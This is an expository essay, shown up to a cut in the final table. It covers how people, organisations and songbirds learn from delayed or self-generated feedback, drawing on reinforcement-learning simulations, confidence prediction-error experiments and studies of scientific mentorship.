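Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, simulated this problem for organisations, whose actions are often useful only because they prepare for later ones. The simulated organisation faces ten switches, which have 1,024 possible combinations. In each period it can flip one switch or none. Only the combination with all ten switches on brings a reward, and the organisation cannot see how close it is. After finding the solution, it starts again from a random combination, keeping what it has learned.

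The researchers compared two kinds of learner, each averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. One learned only from actual payoffs. The other used the temporal-difference rule with a discount factor of 0.9, so reaching a position it already valued counted as a partial success. Both needed more than 1,000 periods on average for the first search. After 100 searches, the payoff-only learner took about 192 periods and the temporal-difference learner took about 22.

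The first learner relied on actual payoffs and so learned only about positions one flip from the solution, which meant it wandered at random until it reached one. The second learner was faster because it gradually gave value to positions further out. Starting from the farthest position, it needed an average of 32 periods, against nearly 200 for the first. It didn't have to know the whole landscape. Most of its searches still began with some random wandering, but once it reached a position it recognised, 92% of its moves took it closer to the solution.

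Denrell and colleagues use an example from Herbert Simon to show how much such clues help. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, has 100¹⁰ possible combinations. If a fault makes the lock click whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, a thief needs only about 500 tries on average.

The learned values, which the researchers call a "mental model", rank positions but don't include the reasons one is better than another, so they are not a causal model. A manager with only this kind of ranking might know that projects with a working prototype usually do well, but not whether a prototype would help a project that lacks customers. The simulated learner also learned its values from repeated successes. Its advantage was already substantial between the fifth and the twentieth search, but someone with five-year projects finishes only six in a career.

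### When the model is wrong

A learner who gets few repetitions might try to learn more from each success by crediting more of the actions that preceded it. In the simulations, a learner that passed credit back 30 moves improved quickly over the first few searches and then levelled off. A learner that passed it back one move started more slowly but eventually found the solution faster. The first success comes at the end of a mostly random walk, so a learner that credits the last 30 moves makes many useless ones part of its routine. Denrell and colleagues call this superstitious learning. A scientist does something similar if, after one successful project, she insists on the same weekly meetings and brand of reagent on every later project.

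An incomplete model can also mislead. In *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, Fang and Levinthal (2009) found that in problems with several stages, always following a partial model can work worse than sometimes departing from it. Experimenting is usually justified by its later benefits, despite worse results at first. In these problems, it could also improve near-term results, because the model described only part of the problem.

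Errors in a causal model can be particularly hard to notice. Suppose the student blames her failures on old equipment when she is really choosing poor problems. She buys better equipment and expects her chance of success to rise from 33% to 60%, but it stays the same. The probability of three more failures in a row is 6% if she is right and 30% if she is wrong, so fifteen years of unbroken failure would shift the odds against her theory by a factor of less than five. Meanwhile, she would seem to be making progress because the new equipment gives her cleaner data every week.

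She would do better to test the theory's separate predictions. If equipment is the problem, repeated measurements of the same sample should disagree, and she can check that in an afternoon. This quick test is possible because the theory explains how the failure happened. If she believed only that new equipment improves results, she would have nothing to check before the next dissertation.

### Subgoals as a source of errors

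People rarely work on a five-year project as a single task. They try to get an instrument working, then finish a pilot, then write a paper. Hierarchical reinforcement learning describes how a learner could use such subgoals. Its motivation, according to *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013), is that simple reinforcement learning performs poorly as tasks grow larger. A hierarchical learner can choose a whole subroutine, such as "run a pilot", the way an ordinary learner chooses a single action.

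Learning then happens at two levels. Within a subroutine, the learner judges each action by whether it brings the subgoal closer, and reaching the subgoal earns a pseudo-reward, an internal reward that may have no worth of its own. When the subroutine ends, the learner judges the whole subroutine by whether it improved the prospects of reaching the main goal. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of adding cream while making coffee. Someone learning to make coffee can learn to pour the cream well even though adding it isn't the reward.

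Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues used a video game to test whether human brains produce a separate error for subgoals. Players steered a truck to a package and then to a house, and on some deliveries the package suddenly jumped. The useful jumps changed the distance to the package without changing the total length of the route to the house. A hierarchical learner should register an error after such a jump, but an ordinary learner should not.

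Suppose the truck starts four steps from the package, and the house is four steps beyond it. After one step, the driver expects to be three steps from the package and seven from the end. Instead the package jumps to a place five steps from the truck and two from the house, so the end is still seven steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at each goal, the errors are:

error for the delivery = 0.9 × 0.9⁷ − 0.9⁸ = 0

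error for the package = 0.9 × 0.9⁵ − 0.9⁴ ≈ −0.12

Nine people played the game while researchers recorded electrical brain activity from their scalps. Jumps that moved the package further away produced a more negative voltage than jumps that changed neither distance, and the pattern resembled the response to disappointing rewards. In a brain-imaging experiment with 30 other people, activity rose with the size of the setback in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that also responds to disappointing rewards. In a third experiment, with 14 people, the package moved closer, and activity in the right nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose with the size of the advance.

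An ordinary learner would register these errors too if the players simply found it rewarding to pick up the package. To check for this, the researchers let 22 other people choose which of two packages to deliver. These people strongly preferred the shorter total route, and the distance to the package had no detectable effect on their choice. They treated the package as a means of making the delivery, even though the earlier players' brains had responded to its movements.

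The players already knew the game, so the experiments showed prediction errors but not whether anyone learned from them. The researchers also could not tell whether dopamine carried the signal. If it did, the brain would need a way to separate errors about the package from errors about the delivery. *Subgoal and Goal-Related Prediction Errors* (2018), a follow-up with 30 people, found that the medial prefrontal cortex responded to advances towards a subgoal. But when a jump changed the prospects of both the subgoal and the main goal, activity there reflected only the main goal.

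Goals can be much more abstract than a package. McDougle and colleagues reported in 2022 that unfamiliar images could serve as rewards when people learned that the images meant success. The images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, and the results suggested that the prefrontal cortex helps give such goals their value. This makes it more plausible that a pilot study with a clear answer could reward a student who has never had one before.

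The student still has to decide which subgoals to adopt. Correa and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making their performance much worse. When people chose subgoals on networks of connected points, their choices best fitted a preference for points that lie on many of the shortest routes between other points. A reliable way to measure a protein is a similar subgoal for the student, because most projects she might take up will need one.

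People also have to learn the subroutines themselves. Li and Collins (2025), in *An algorithmic account for how humans efficiently learn*, studied 1,026 people who had to find the right keys to open pairs of treasure chests. The key to the second chest depended on the colour of the first. People began with simplified rules that ignored some of the colour differences, and gradually expanded them into a hierarchy that they could partly reuse when the keys changed. Each person made about 1,000 choices and always learned immediately whether a key was right. Researchers can get roughly this much practice at the parts of a project, but not at whole projects.

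If the student runs four pilots a year, she will have finished 20 by the end of her doctorate, and she can become good at running them. But finishing pilots won't show her whether they lead to better dissertations. In the delivery game, when the package jumped closer to the truck, players' brains registered progress even though the delivery was no nearer. The players could see the whole route on the screen, so they wouldn't mistake getting closer to the package for getting closer to the delivery, but a scientist who finishes a pilot can't see how far she is from a discovery.

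### A strategy that outlasts its author

A decision is a harder test of these mechanisms when the person who made it never sees the result. Suppose a research director at a drug company moves its chemists from improving known compounds to searching for new ones. She leaves after four years. Eight years later the company has a successful drug, but by then it has merged with another firm, doubled its research budget and hired two more directors.

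Memory works badly here because the director may never learn the details of how her decision turned out, and the successors who see the result don't know what she expected. The company's records can be used to compare the result with her expectations only if she wrote down her reasons and predictions.

Even a director who heard everything would learn little from the result alone. Suppose her strategy raised the chance of a successful drug from 30% to 35% and nothing else changed. After one success, someone who began with even odds would be only 54% confident that the strategy was better. A failure would be just as ambiguous. *Cautious Exploitation* describes the same difficulty in product development, where a bad result may mean that a once successful approach has stopped working, or may only be an aberration.

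With a causal model, the director can conclude more. She might trace the drug back to a compound that her chemists found in her second year and would never have considered under the old strategy. Her strategy then clearly contributed to this drug. But the old strategy might have led to a different drug, perhaps a better one and sooner. The company didn't continue the old strategy, so she has to use the model to estimate what it would have produced, and she can't use the actual result to correct that estimate.

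The success of the director's strategy also depends on her successors. When Denrell and colleagues replaced actors in their simulated organisation with newcomers who knew nothing, good early moves often led to positions where nobody knew what to do next. In one version, each actor had a 10% chance of being replaced halfway through the 100 searches. The time needed to find the solution rose about tenfold, to more than 300 periods. With a 50% chance, it rose above 1,100, about as long as the first search. Losing actors close to the solution did the most immediate harm. If the drug company lost the people who knew how to run clinical trials, a promising compound from the director's strategy could fail for reasons unrelated to her choice.

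Turnover did have a benefit in that version, in which the organisation passed credit back 50 moves and had learned superstitious routines. Losing some of these routines eventually made searches slightly faster, after a long and damaging disruption. The solution stayed in the same place throughout, which Denrell and colleagues name as a limit of their work. A drug company's rivals, regulators and technology all change in twelve years, so a value that was accurate when the director learned it may be wrong by the time her successors use it.

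Most of what the director can learn during her four years comes from subgoals. Within months she can see whether the new search produces compounds that bind to their target, and within two or three years whether any are safe in animals. She can use those results to improve how her chemists search. To judge the strategy as a whole, she also needs to know how often such compounds become successful drugs, and she will see no evidence of that in her time there. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* points out that an organisation can also draw on knowledge from outside its own experience. The director will have to get that figure from people who have seen other projects through to the end, and if they are wrong, she will not find out before she leaves.

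## Judging one's own work without an outside verdict

When the doctoral student finds a flaw in her own proposal, she has compared it with a standard, her idea of a good proposal. She can give herself this feedback within minutes, as often as she wants. Whether it improves her skill depends on whether her standard is right.

Curiosity may keep her reading about a problem all night, but she can't use it to judge whether the proposal is good. She can't use her confidence either if she feels equally sure of everything she writes. Confidence is useful feedback only if it is stronger for her better work.

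A researcher runs an experiment because she doesn't know what it will show, but she doesn't need to know the right answer to judge her own work. People can often recognise a fault they don't know how to repair, as a listener can hear that a singer is flat without being able to sing.

### Learning from changes in confidence

Confidence can drive learning in much the same way as reward, through a prediction error:

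confidence prediction error = present confidence − expected confidence

Expected confidence is a running average of the learner's past confidence. After each attempt, it moves a fraction of the way towards her current confidence.

Suppose the student classifies cells under a microscope and is usually 60% sure of her answer. With one cell she is 80% sure, so the error is +0.2, and she becomes more likely to look for the same features again. If her expectation moves halfway toward 80%, it rises to 70%. The next time she is 80% sure, the error is only +0.1, so her confidence has to keep rising for her to keep getting positive errors.

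Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, looked for this signal in the brains of 29 women. The women saw faint striped patches for a tenth of a second and judged which way the stripes tilted. They rated their confidence before each answer, and nobody told them whether they were right. During training, the contrast they needed to get about 80% of answers right fell from 8.6% to 7.7%. They improved only at orientations close to the one they had practised, and the researchers could still detect the benefit ten weeks later.

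The researchers' model of the learner connects the parts that detect a tilt to the parts that decide on an answer. Active connections get stronger when confidence is higher than expected and weaker when it is lower. In the model fitted to the women's answers, connections that carried useful information grew stronger over the session, and those that carried noise grew weaker.

Activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to reward prediction errors, rose and fell with the confidence prediction error. Women with a stronger signal there tended to improve more. The correlation was 0.40 on the left side of the brain and 0.27 on the right, where it was not statistically significant. Nobody manipulated the women's confidence, so the experiment doesn't prove that confidence caused the learning. It could have, because the women were close to guessing when they felt unsure, and their accuracy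 rose steadily with their confidence.

If people learn from their own confidence, those whose confidence is a better guide to their accuracy should learn more. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018), in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, explain why with the example of a radiologist who can confirm a tumour only through surgery. Some of her patients have been exposed to a chemical. If she is surer of her correct diagnoses than of her mistakes, she can give more weight to the diagnoses she is sure of and notice that the exposed patients have cancer more often.

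Their experiment gave 65 people a similar problem. On each of 600 trials, people saw a shape and then judged which of two circles contained more dots, without feedback. One shape preceded a "left" answer 75% of the time, another preceded a "right" answer 75% of the time, and a third did not predict the answer. At the end, 35 people correctly said what all three shapes meant.

In a separate session, the researchers measured how well each person's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is the ideal score given the person's accuracy. People who had worked out the shapes averaged 0.97, and the others averaged 0.76. The link remained after the researchers allowed for differences in memory and in skill at judging dots. The evidence comes from differences between people, and the gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

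Good self-evaluation also helps people learn from outside feedback. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (Frömer, Nassar and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 40 people learned to press a button after a particular interval. Before seeing how far off they were, they predicted their error and rated their confidence in the prediction. Those whose confidence better matched the precision of their predictions learned faster. The researchers compare this to throwing darts, where a player who knows the dart slipped has no reason to change her aim. Likewise, a student who knows she contaminated her samples shouldn't abandon her hypothesis when the experiment fails.

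### Confidence without new evidence

Confidence can also grow when people have nothing new to learn from, unlike the women in the first experiment, who had a new striped patch to look at each time. In *The value of confidence*, Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022) had people choose between symbols that paid different amounts of money. At first, people saw how much each choice earned. Then, for 5 to 15 choices, they still earned money but could not see how much. The analysis covered 64 people.

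During the choices without feedback, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not change. The model that best fitted their choices raised the value of a chosen symbol whenever confidence was above its running average:

new value = old value + γ × (present confidence − expected confidence)

Here γ sets how strongly confidence changes value, and is not the discount factor of earlier sections. This creates a loop that uses no information about a symbol's payoffs. A person who thinks a symbol is valuable chooses it confidently, the confidence raises the value they give it, and they choose it more confidently the next time.

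Ptasczynski and colleagues suggest that the loop might help people retain what they have learned, but they caution that most of the effects were weak and could be false positives. People's own ratings of the symbols did not shift significantly as expected, and the slight gain in accuracy that the model predicted did not appear. The evidence that confidence rose was stronger (p = 0.002), which is a reason not to treat growing confidence as a sign of growing skill.

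### Birds that hear their own mistakes

The most direct evidence that a brain can produce its own teaching signal comes from songbirds. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until he can reproduce it, with no food or other reward for getting it right. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, compare this to practising the piano, where an A-sharp is a mistake only if the pianist meant to play something else.

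The researchers recorded from 125 neurons in the dopamine area of 26 singing birds. In a little under half of the songs, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one syllable, so that the bird seemed to hear himself sing it badly. Seventeen of the neurons fired 75% less on average after a distorted syllable. When the computer left the syllable alone, the same neurons fired 77% more than usual at the moment the distortion would have come.

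In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. When the computer left the often-distorted syllable undistorted, firing rose by 67%, compared with 22% for the other syllable. The response therefore depended on how well that syllable had gone recently, just as a confidence prediction error depends on expected confidence.

To test whether the birds simply disliked the noise, the researchers played distorted and undistorted recordings of the same songs while the birds were silent. The neurons did not respond differently to the two. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* adds that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in this area connect to the song circuits, and that these were the ones that signalled errors in the song. Many of the others became more active at bursts of noise. In these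 birds, at least, the signal for a poor performance is separate from the signal for an unpleasant sound.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, found the same kind of signal during normal learning, without distorting anything. They separated six young males from other birds at about 47 days old and followed them from day 61 to day 100. Finches have usually memorised their tutor's song by the age of separation. Dopamine was higher after a syllable that was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than his last eleven attempts, and lower after one that was further away. Later the same day, his singing tended to shift toward the versions that had been followed by more dopamine.

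Those recordings show only correlations, but other experiments changed dopamine directly. Kasdin and colleagues describe studies in which researchers stimulated the dopamine connections whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* found that Bengalese finches, a different species, had trouble correcting errors they heard in their own song when they had less dopamine.

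The finches improved for weeks with no tutor present, which shows that self-evaluation can support a long stretch of learning. They had two advantages over a scientist. They heard each syllable as they sang it, and they had a complete example of a good song in memory. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) models how that memory could produce the error signals. The simulated circuit learned to cancel out the tutor's song and then responded mainly to departures from it. Those responses were enough to train a simple program to copy the song. The circuit would presumably have worked just as well with a bad song, since nothing in it checks the quality of the example. Scientists have no example of their next discovery to compare their work against, and much of what they use instead comes from mentors.

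### Emotion as a verdict

A scientist who feels uneasy about a plan before she can say what is wrong with it may be using emotion to evaluate her work. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people depend on such feelings. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Many still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions about money, work and other people. According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, people learn from past results to associate options with bodily feelings, which steer them away from bad options before they have reasoned about them. He proposed that the brain damage had deprived his patients of this guidance.

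He and his colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but sometimes impose such large losses that anyone who keeps choosing them loses money overall. The other two pay less per card, but players who stick with them make money overall. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, while the patients kept returning to the bad ones. The healthy players, unlike the patients, also began to sweat slightly more before they drew from a bad deck, apparently before they could say which decks were bad.

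Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the claim that players felt which decks were better before they knew it. They asked healthy players much more detailed questions during the game. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough about the decks' payoffs to explain their choices, and they described the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Their play could therefore be explained without an unconscious bodily signal. The patients' behaviour may also have another explanation: they may have had trouble giving up an early preference for the bad decks, which look better at first.

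Maia and McClelland's results are compatible with emotion playing a part in evaluation, since a player can both know that a deck is bad and feel uneasy about it. But the task is weak evidence about how people judge work without results, because players see what they have won or lost after every card, and any feelings about the decks come from that feedback. At best, then, emotion acts as a quick estimate of value. An experienced investigator's unease about a plan may summarise dozens of projects she has watched fail, but a first-year student may feel uneasy about the same plan only because it is unfamiliar.

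### How accurate people are about themselves

Most research on self-assessment compares people's ratings of their own ability with their test scores. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined the results of many earlier reviews, with data on more than 330,000 people according to Iowa State University (2014). The average correlation was 0.29, and the individual reviews ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that when two people rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating performs better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

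People judged themselves more accurately when the skill was specific rather than broad, and when the task was simple or familiar and had an objective measure. They were good judges of their ability in a language and poor judges of their non-verbal skills. The researchers' explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think*, is that people get more accurate feedback in some areas than in others. A speaker soon finds out whether others understand her, but people seldom hear how their gestures and expressions come across. If that is right, people judge themselves worst in wicked environments, where feedback is poor and they most need to rely on their own judgement.

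Trained professionals can also misjudge their own competence. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with outside measures. In HealthDay's *Doctors Often Overestimate Their Expertise*, Davis says doctors misjudged their competence in two-thirds of the 17 studies. This matters because doctors have to keep training throughout their careers and usually decide for themselves where they are weak. A doctor who wrongly believes she gives joint injections well will probably take a course in something else.

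These figures are discouraging, but they measure whether people know how they compare with others. To learn from her own judgement, the student instead has to know which of her own attempts are better, and she could be good at that without knowing how she ranks among students.

Even poor judgement of her own attempts could help her if its errors were random. Suppose her ratings of her drafts correlated at only 0.29 with their true quality. She would need about twelve times as many drafts as a perfect judge (1 ÷ 0.29²) to find out which of two ways of writing was better. If a draft takes a week, writing twelve still takes far less time than the five years she would wait for a single result. More ratings would not correct a bias, such as a tendency to favour fashionable problems.

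### How a wrong standard builds confidence

Suppose a researcher chooses between fashionable and unfashionable problems. She would succeed on 30% of the fashionable ones, because many rivals are working on them, and 35% of the unfashionable ones. But she feels 60% confident about fashionable problems and 50% confident about unfashionable ones, so she ranks them in the wrong order.

She starts by choosing fashionable and unfashionable problems equally often, so her expected confidence is 55%. Each fashionable problem gives her a confidence prediction error of +5 points and each unfashionable one gives −5, so she gradually chooses fashionable problems more often.

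| Share of fashionable problems | Average confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 32.5% |
| 70% | 57% | 31.5% |
| 90% | 59% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% |

Her confidence rises while her success rate falls slightly. Once she works only on fashionable problems, her confidence matches her expectation and the errors stop, so it looks to her as though she has finished learning.

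Uniform overconfidence would have done less damage. A colleague who overrated every problem by 25 points would feel 55% confident about fashionable problems and 60% confident about unfashionable ones. She would be more overconfident on average than the first researcher, who overrates fashionable problems by 30 points and unfashionable ones by 15. But she would rank the two kinds correctly, and subtracting expected confidence cancels any error that is the same for every option. Her prediction errors would therefore lead her to unfashionable problems, and her success rate would rise to 35%.

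The first researcher would learn from finished projects that she is overconfident much sooner than she would learn to choose better problems. By the standard of proof used in the earlier calculations, she would need about 20 fashionable projects to show that her 60% confidence was too high for problems that succeed 30% of the time, but about 1,370 projects of each kind to show that unfashionable problems do better. She could therefore learn to estimate her chances accurately and still choose the wrong problems for the rest of her career.

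### Ten years alone

A biologist who works for ten years without colleagues or reviewers, and never learns which of her results held up, has only her own judgement to go on.

She could still become much better at laboratory work, because she has correct standards that she can apply herself. Two measurements of the same sample should agree. She can prepare samples containing known amounts of a protein, hide the labels, and see whether her method recovers the right amounts. These checks can show her within days whether a change in technique helped, so her effective horizon for these skills is short. She could also get better at finding gaps in her own arguments, if she already knows what a valid argument looks like.

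A researcher's judgement of which findings to believe could get worse over ten years. Suppose she tests 100 hypotheses in that time, of which 10 are true. With careful statistics, she detects 8 of the true ones and gets a false alarm on 5% of the other 90, which produces four or five false findings, so nearly two-thirds of her findings are real. Then suppose she gets into the habit of analysing each data set in several ways and keeping the most convincing version. She detects 9 of the true hypotheses, but her false-alarm rate rises to 20%, which produces 18 false findings, so only a third of her findings are real.

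To her, the new habit looks like progress. She has about twice as many findings as before, and each looks cleaner than her earlier ones. Every clean result leaves her more confident than she expected, which strengthens the habit. More years of the same work would not reveal the mistake, because she judges results by how convincing they look.

She could catch many of the false findings by repeating her experiments on new samples, with the analysis fixed in advance. She would begin to learn which results held up, which is a kind of outcome feedback. Repeating an experiment wouldn't expose a fault common to both runs, such as a contaminated chemical from the same bottle. She also wouldn't learn whether a finding that held up was worth ten years of work, because that depends partly on what other scientists can do with it.

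## What mentors supply

The biologist who worked alone for ten years could check her measurements, but she couldn't find out whether her questions were worth asking. A mentor who had watched other scientists spend decades on similar questions might have told her in an afternoon. Mentors also help in ways that teach nothing, such as finding people jobs, which makes it hard to measure how much people learn from them.

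### Four kinds of help

The doctoral student's supervisor gives her examples to imitate, as when he abandons a year's work because a control experiment failed. He judges her work in progress, telling her, for example, that her proposal depends on a measurement nobody can make. In time he gives her a standard she can apply alone, and she begins to notice impossible measurements before he reads the proposal. He also gives her access to resources and people, lending her a microscope and recommending her to a colleague who is hiring.

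A mentor's examples, verdicts and standards can make a student better at research. Access can make her more successful without improving her skill, since the same recommendation might have got a weaker student the same job. Careers, prizes and citations depend on both skill and access, so they are poor measures of what a mentor has taught. It helps to look at what happens after the mentor leaves, when the student no longer gets his verdicts but keeps any standard she has learned.

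She can learn his standard from prediction errors. Before each weekly meeting, she writes down what she expects him to say about her latest plan, and then compares it with what he says. In five years she makes about 250 such comparisons, while her dissertation gives her one final result. She can therefore learn to predict his verdicts long before she could learn to predict results. (Cotra makes a related comparison with children, who seek adults' approval.)

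### How a verdict carries old results

Suppose that dissertations in a student's field succeed 50% of the time if they begin with a pilot study and 20% of the time if they don't. Showing that difference takes about 36 dissertations of each kind, by the formula for comparing success rates. At five years each, those 72 dissertations take 360 years of work. A supervisor who has followed two or three dissertations a year for thirty years has seen that many, and he can pass on what he learned from them by telling the student to run a pilot first.

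She can also borrow her supervisor's value estimates for situations she has never been in. When her pilot fails, she might guess that her chance of success has dropped from 33% to 5%, and give up. Her supervisor has seen many projects recover from a failed pilot, and he puts the chance at 25%. With his estimate, her prediction error is −8 percentage points instead of −28, and she redesigns the experiment.

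A mentor's experience can mislead him. If careful students are more likely to run pilot studies, he may credit the pilots with success that came from the students' care. He also can't have learned about small differences from results alone, because that would have required following thousands of projects. If he has a firm opinion about such a difference, it came from a causal argument, from colleagues or from his own supervisor.

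A mentor's time is also scarce. Using her own rough ratings, the student needed about twelve drafts for every one a perfect judge would need. If her supervisor's ratings correlate at 0.6 with the drafts' true quality, she needs fewer than three (1 ÷ 0.6²). But if he reads one draft a month and she writes one a week, getting three ratings from him takes as long as writing and rating twelve drafts herself. As long as his standard is right, she gains much more by learning to rate drafts as well as he does, because she can then apply that standard every week.

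### Knowledge that is hard to write down

In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at which molecular biologists presented unfinished work to their laboratory. Researchers often struggled to think of another explanation for their own data, and their colleagues suggested one. A researcher could hear doubts about a result long before publishing it. The recordings show how laboratories give feedback, but not how much anyone's judgement improved.

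In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how the practical skill of building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in 1970, two years after first getting it to work. Collins interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America.

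No one interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls, or exchanges of staff or students. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed and the builders had to ask for more help. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser also failed.

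The laser builders relied on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully. Collins gives the example of algebra. A teacher can explain in a week how to move a term from one side of an equation to the other, but nobody teaches a pupil that an x in chalk means the same as an x in ink. The builders often didn't know which details mattered. One Canadian scientist realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought unimportant. He noticed it only because of his earlier experience. Another scientist had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

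Secrecy explains some of the failures. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. It's unclear from the interviews how much of the missing knowledge was impossible to write down and how much the authors left out. Still, scientists who didn't know why their own lasers worked could not have written complete instructions. Collins (2001) describes a later case in which missing tacit knowledge accounted for at least part of a long delay in repeating a measurement.

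Access and learning are hard to separate here, because scientists usually needed a personal connection to get into a laboratory where they could learn. One of the twelve transfers of knowledge happened because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other institution. The laser was also a "kind" learning environment, since its builders could switch it on and see whether it worked, a test that a student choosing a research problem doesn't have.

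### Students who lost their professors

Successful scientists tend to have successful students, but this may only mean that good students choose good supervisors. *Fast Track or Failure* found that economics students whose supervisors published a lot were more likely to finish their degrees, seemingly because these supervisors attracted and selected better students. It found no evidence that being supervised by an active researcher helped in itself.

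Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, got around this problem by studying the dismissal of mathematics professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933, the government ordered the removal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. By the end of 1934, the universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost none. Most of the posts stayed empty for years.

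Waldinger used records of all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited the work its professors published from 1925 to 1932. He compared how students' results changed in departments where the dismissals altered the quality of the staff with how they changed in other departments over the same years. This removes the effects of lasting differences between departments and of events that affected the whole country.

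The table shows the estimated effect of raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation, a measure of how much quality typically varied.

| Student's result | Average for all students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had work cited at least once | 30% | +16 points |
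| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and the design handles selection well. The government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, not by how talented their students were. Selection could still affect the results if strong students left the damaged departments or avoided them after 1933, and moving was common at the time. Jewish students also faced persecution, but excluding them didn't change the results. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger also ruled out that students did worse only because fewer professors remained to teach them.

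The study's design does not rule out access to recommendations and contacts as an explanation for the results. Students whose famous professor had fled the country lost these as well as the professor's example and judgments of their work. Waldinger writes that better universities give students both skills and contacts. Becoming a professor depends heavily on contacts, and even citations may depend on them to some extent. The estimates also apply to whole departments, so they include the effects of other professors as well as the student's supervisor.

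### Students of future prizewinners

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of who had trained whom to compare the students of scientists who later won a prize with similar students of other mentors. The first group had joined their mentors before the prize, so its prestige couldn't have attracted them. They were two to four times as likely as the matched students to win prizes, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become "superstars". Uzzi told Chemistry World that a superstar career combined a prize, election to the academy and a place among the most cited 25% of the field.

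Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records. Suppose 10% of exceptionally talented students eventually win a prize, compared with 2% of others, and the records don't distinguish the two groups. If 60% of the future prizewinners' students are exceptionally talented, compared with 10% of the other mentors' students, the future prizewinners' students will win prizes 2.4 times as often even if the mentors teach them nothing. Recruitment would have to differ that much to explain a doubling, but it could, because students may recognise an outstanding scientist before any prize committee does.

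An even more serious problem for this study is that a mentor who wins a major prize gains influence that can help former students win prizes too. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* reports that scientific honours tend to stay within narrow networks of people who trained one another.

One finding does suggest that students learn from their mentors. The most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. If students succeeded mainly by joining a famous scientist's projects, those who stayed closest to that work should have done best. Uzzi argues in Kellogg Insight that students use their mentor's tacit knowledge to do original work. But the most talented students may also be the most independent, and they might have done well with any mentor.

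*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed the records of 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science. It found that postdoctoral mentors (those who supervise the research job that often follows a doctorate) mattered more for success than doctoral supervisors did. This could mean that people learn more from a mentor once they know the basics. But it could also be because postdoctoral mentors can choose people with a visible record and help them just as they start looking for permanent jobs.

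### A randomised trial in Kenya

The surest way to rule out selection is to assign mentors at random. Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2018) did this in *Mentors or Teachers?* with 372 women who ran very small businesses in Dandora, a slum in Nairobi. The women were under 40 and had been in business for less than five years. J-PAL's *Local Mentorship and Business Training to Increase Profits among Microenterprises in Kenya* reports that 124 got a mentor, 129 took business classes and 119 got neither. All received the same cash payment. An earlier version of the paper (Brooks, Donovan and Johnson, 2017) gives the design and monthly results in detail.

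Each mentor was a successful local woman over 40 in the same trade as the woman she mentored. Each pair met weekly for a month at the mentor's business and talked about whatever they thought useful. The classes, taught by staff from a Kenyan university, covered marketing, accounting, costs and business plans.

Women with mentors earned about 20% more than the control group on average over the following year. The classes led more women to keep records (86%, compared with 74% of the control group) but had no detectable effect on profits.

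| Months after the mentoring period | Control group's weekly profit | Extra weekly profit with a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,733 | 313 |
| 2 | 1,412 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,903 | 321 |
| 4 | 1,620 | 995 |
| 7 | 2,438 | 916 |
| 12 | 1,765 | 0 |

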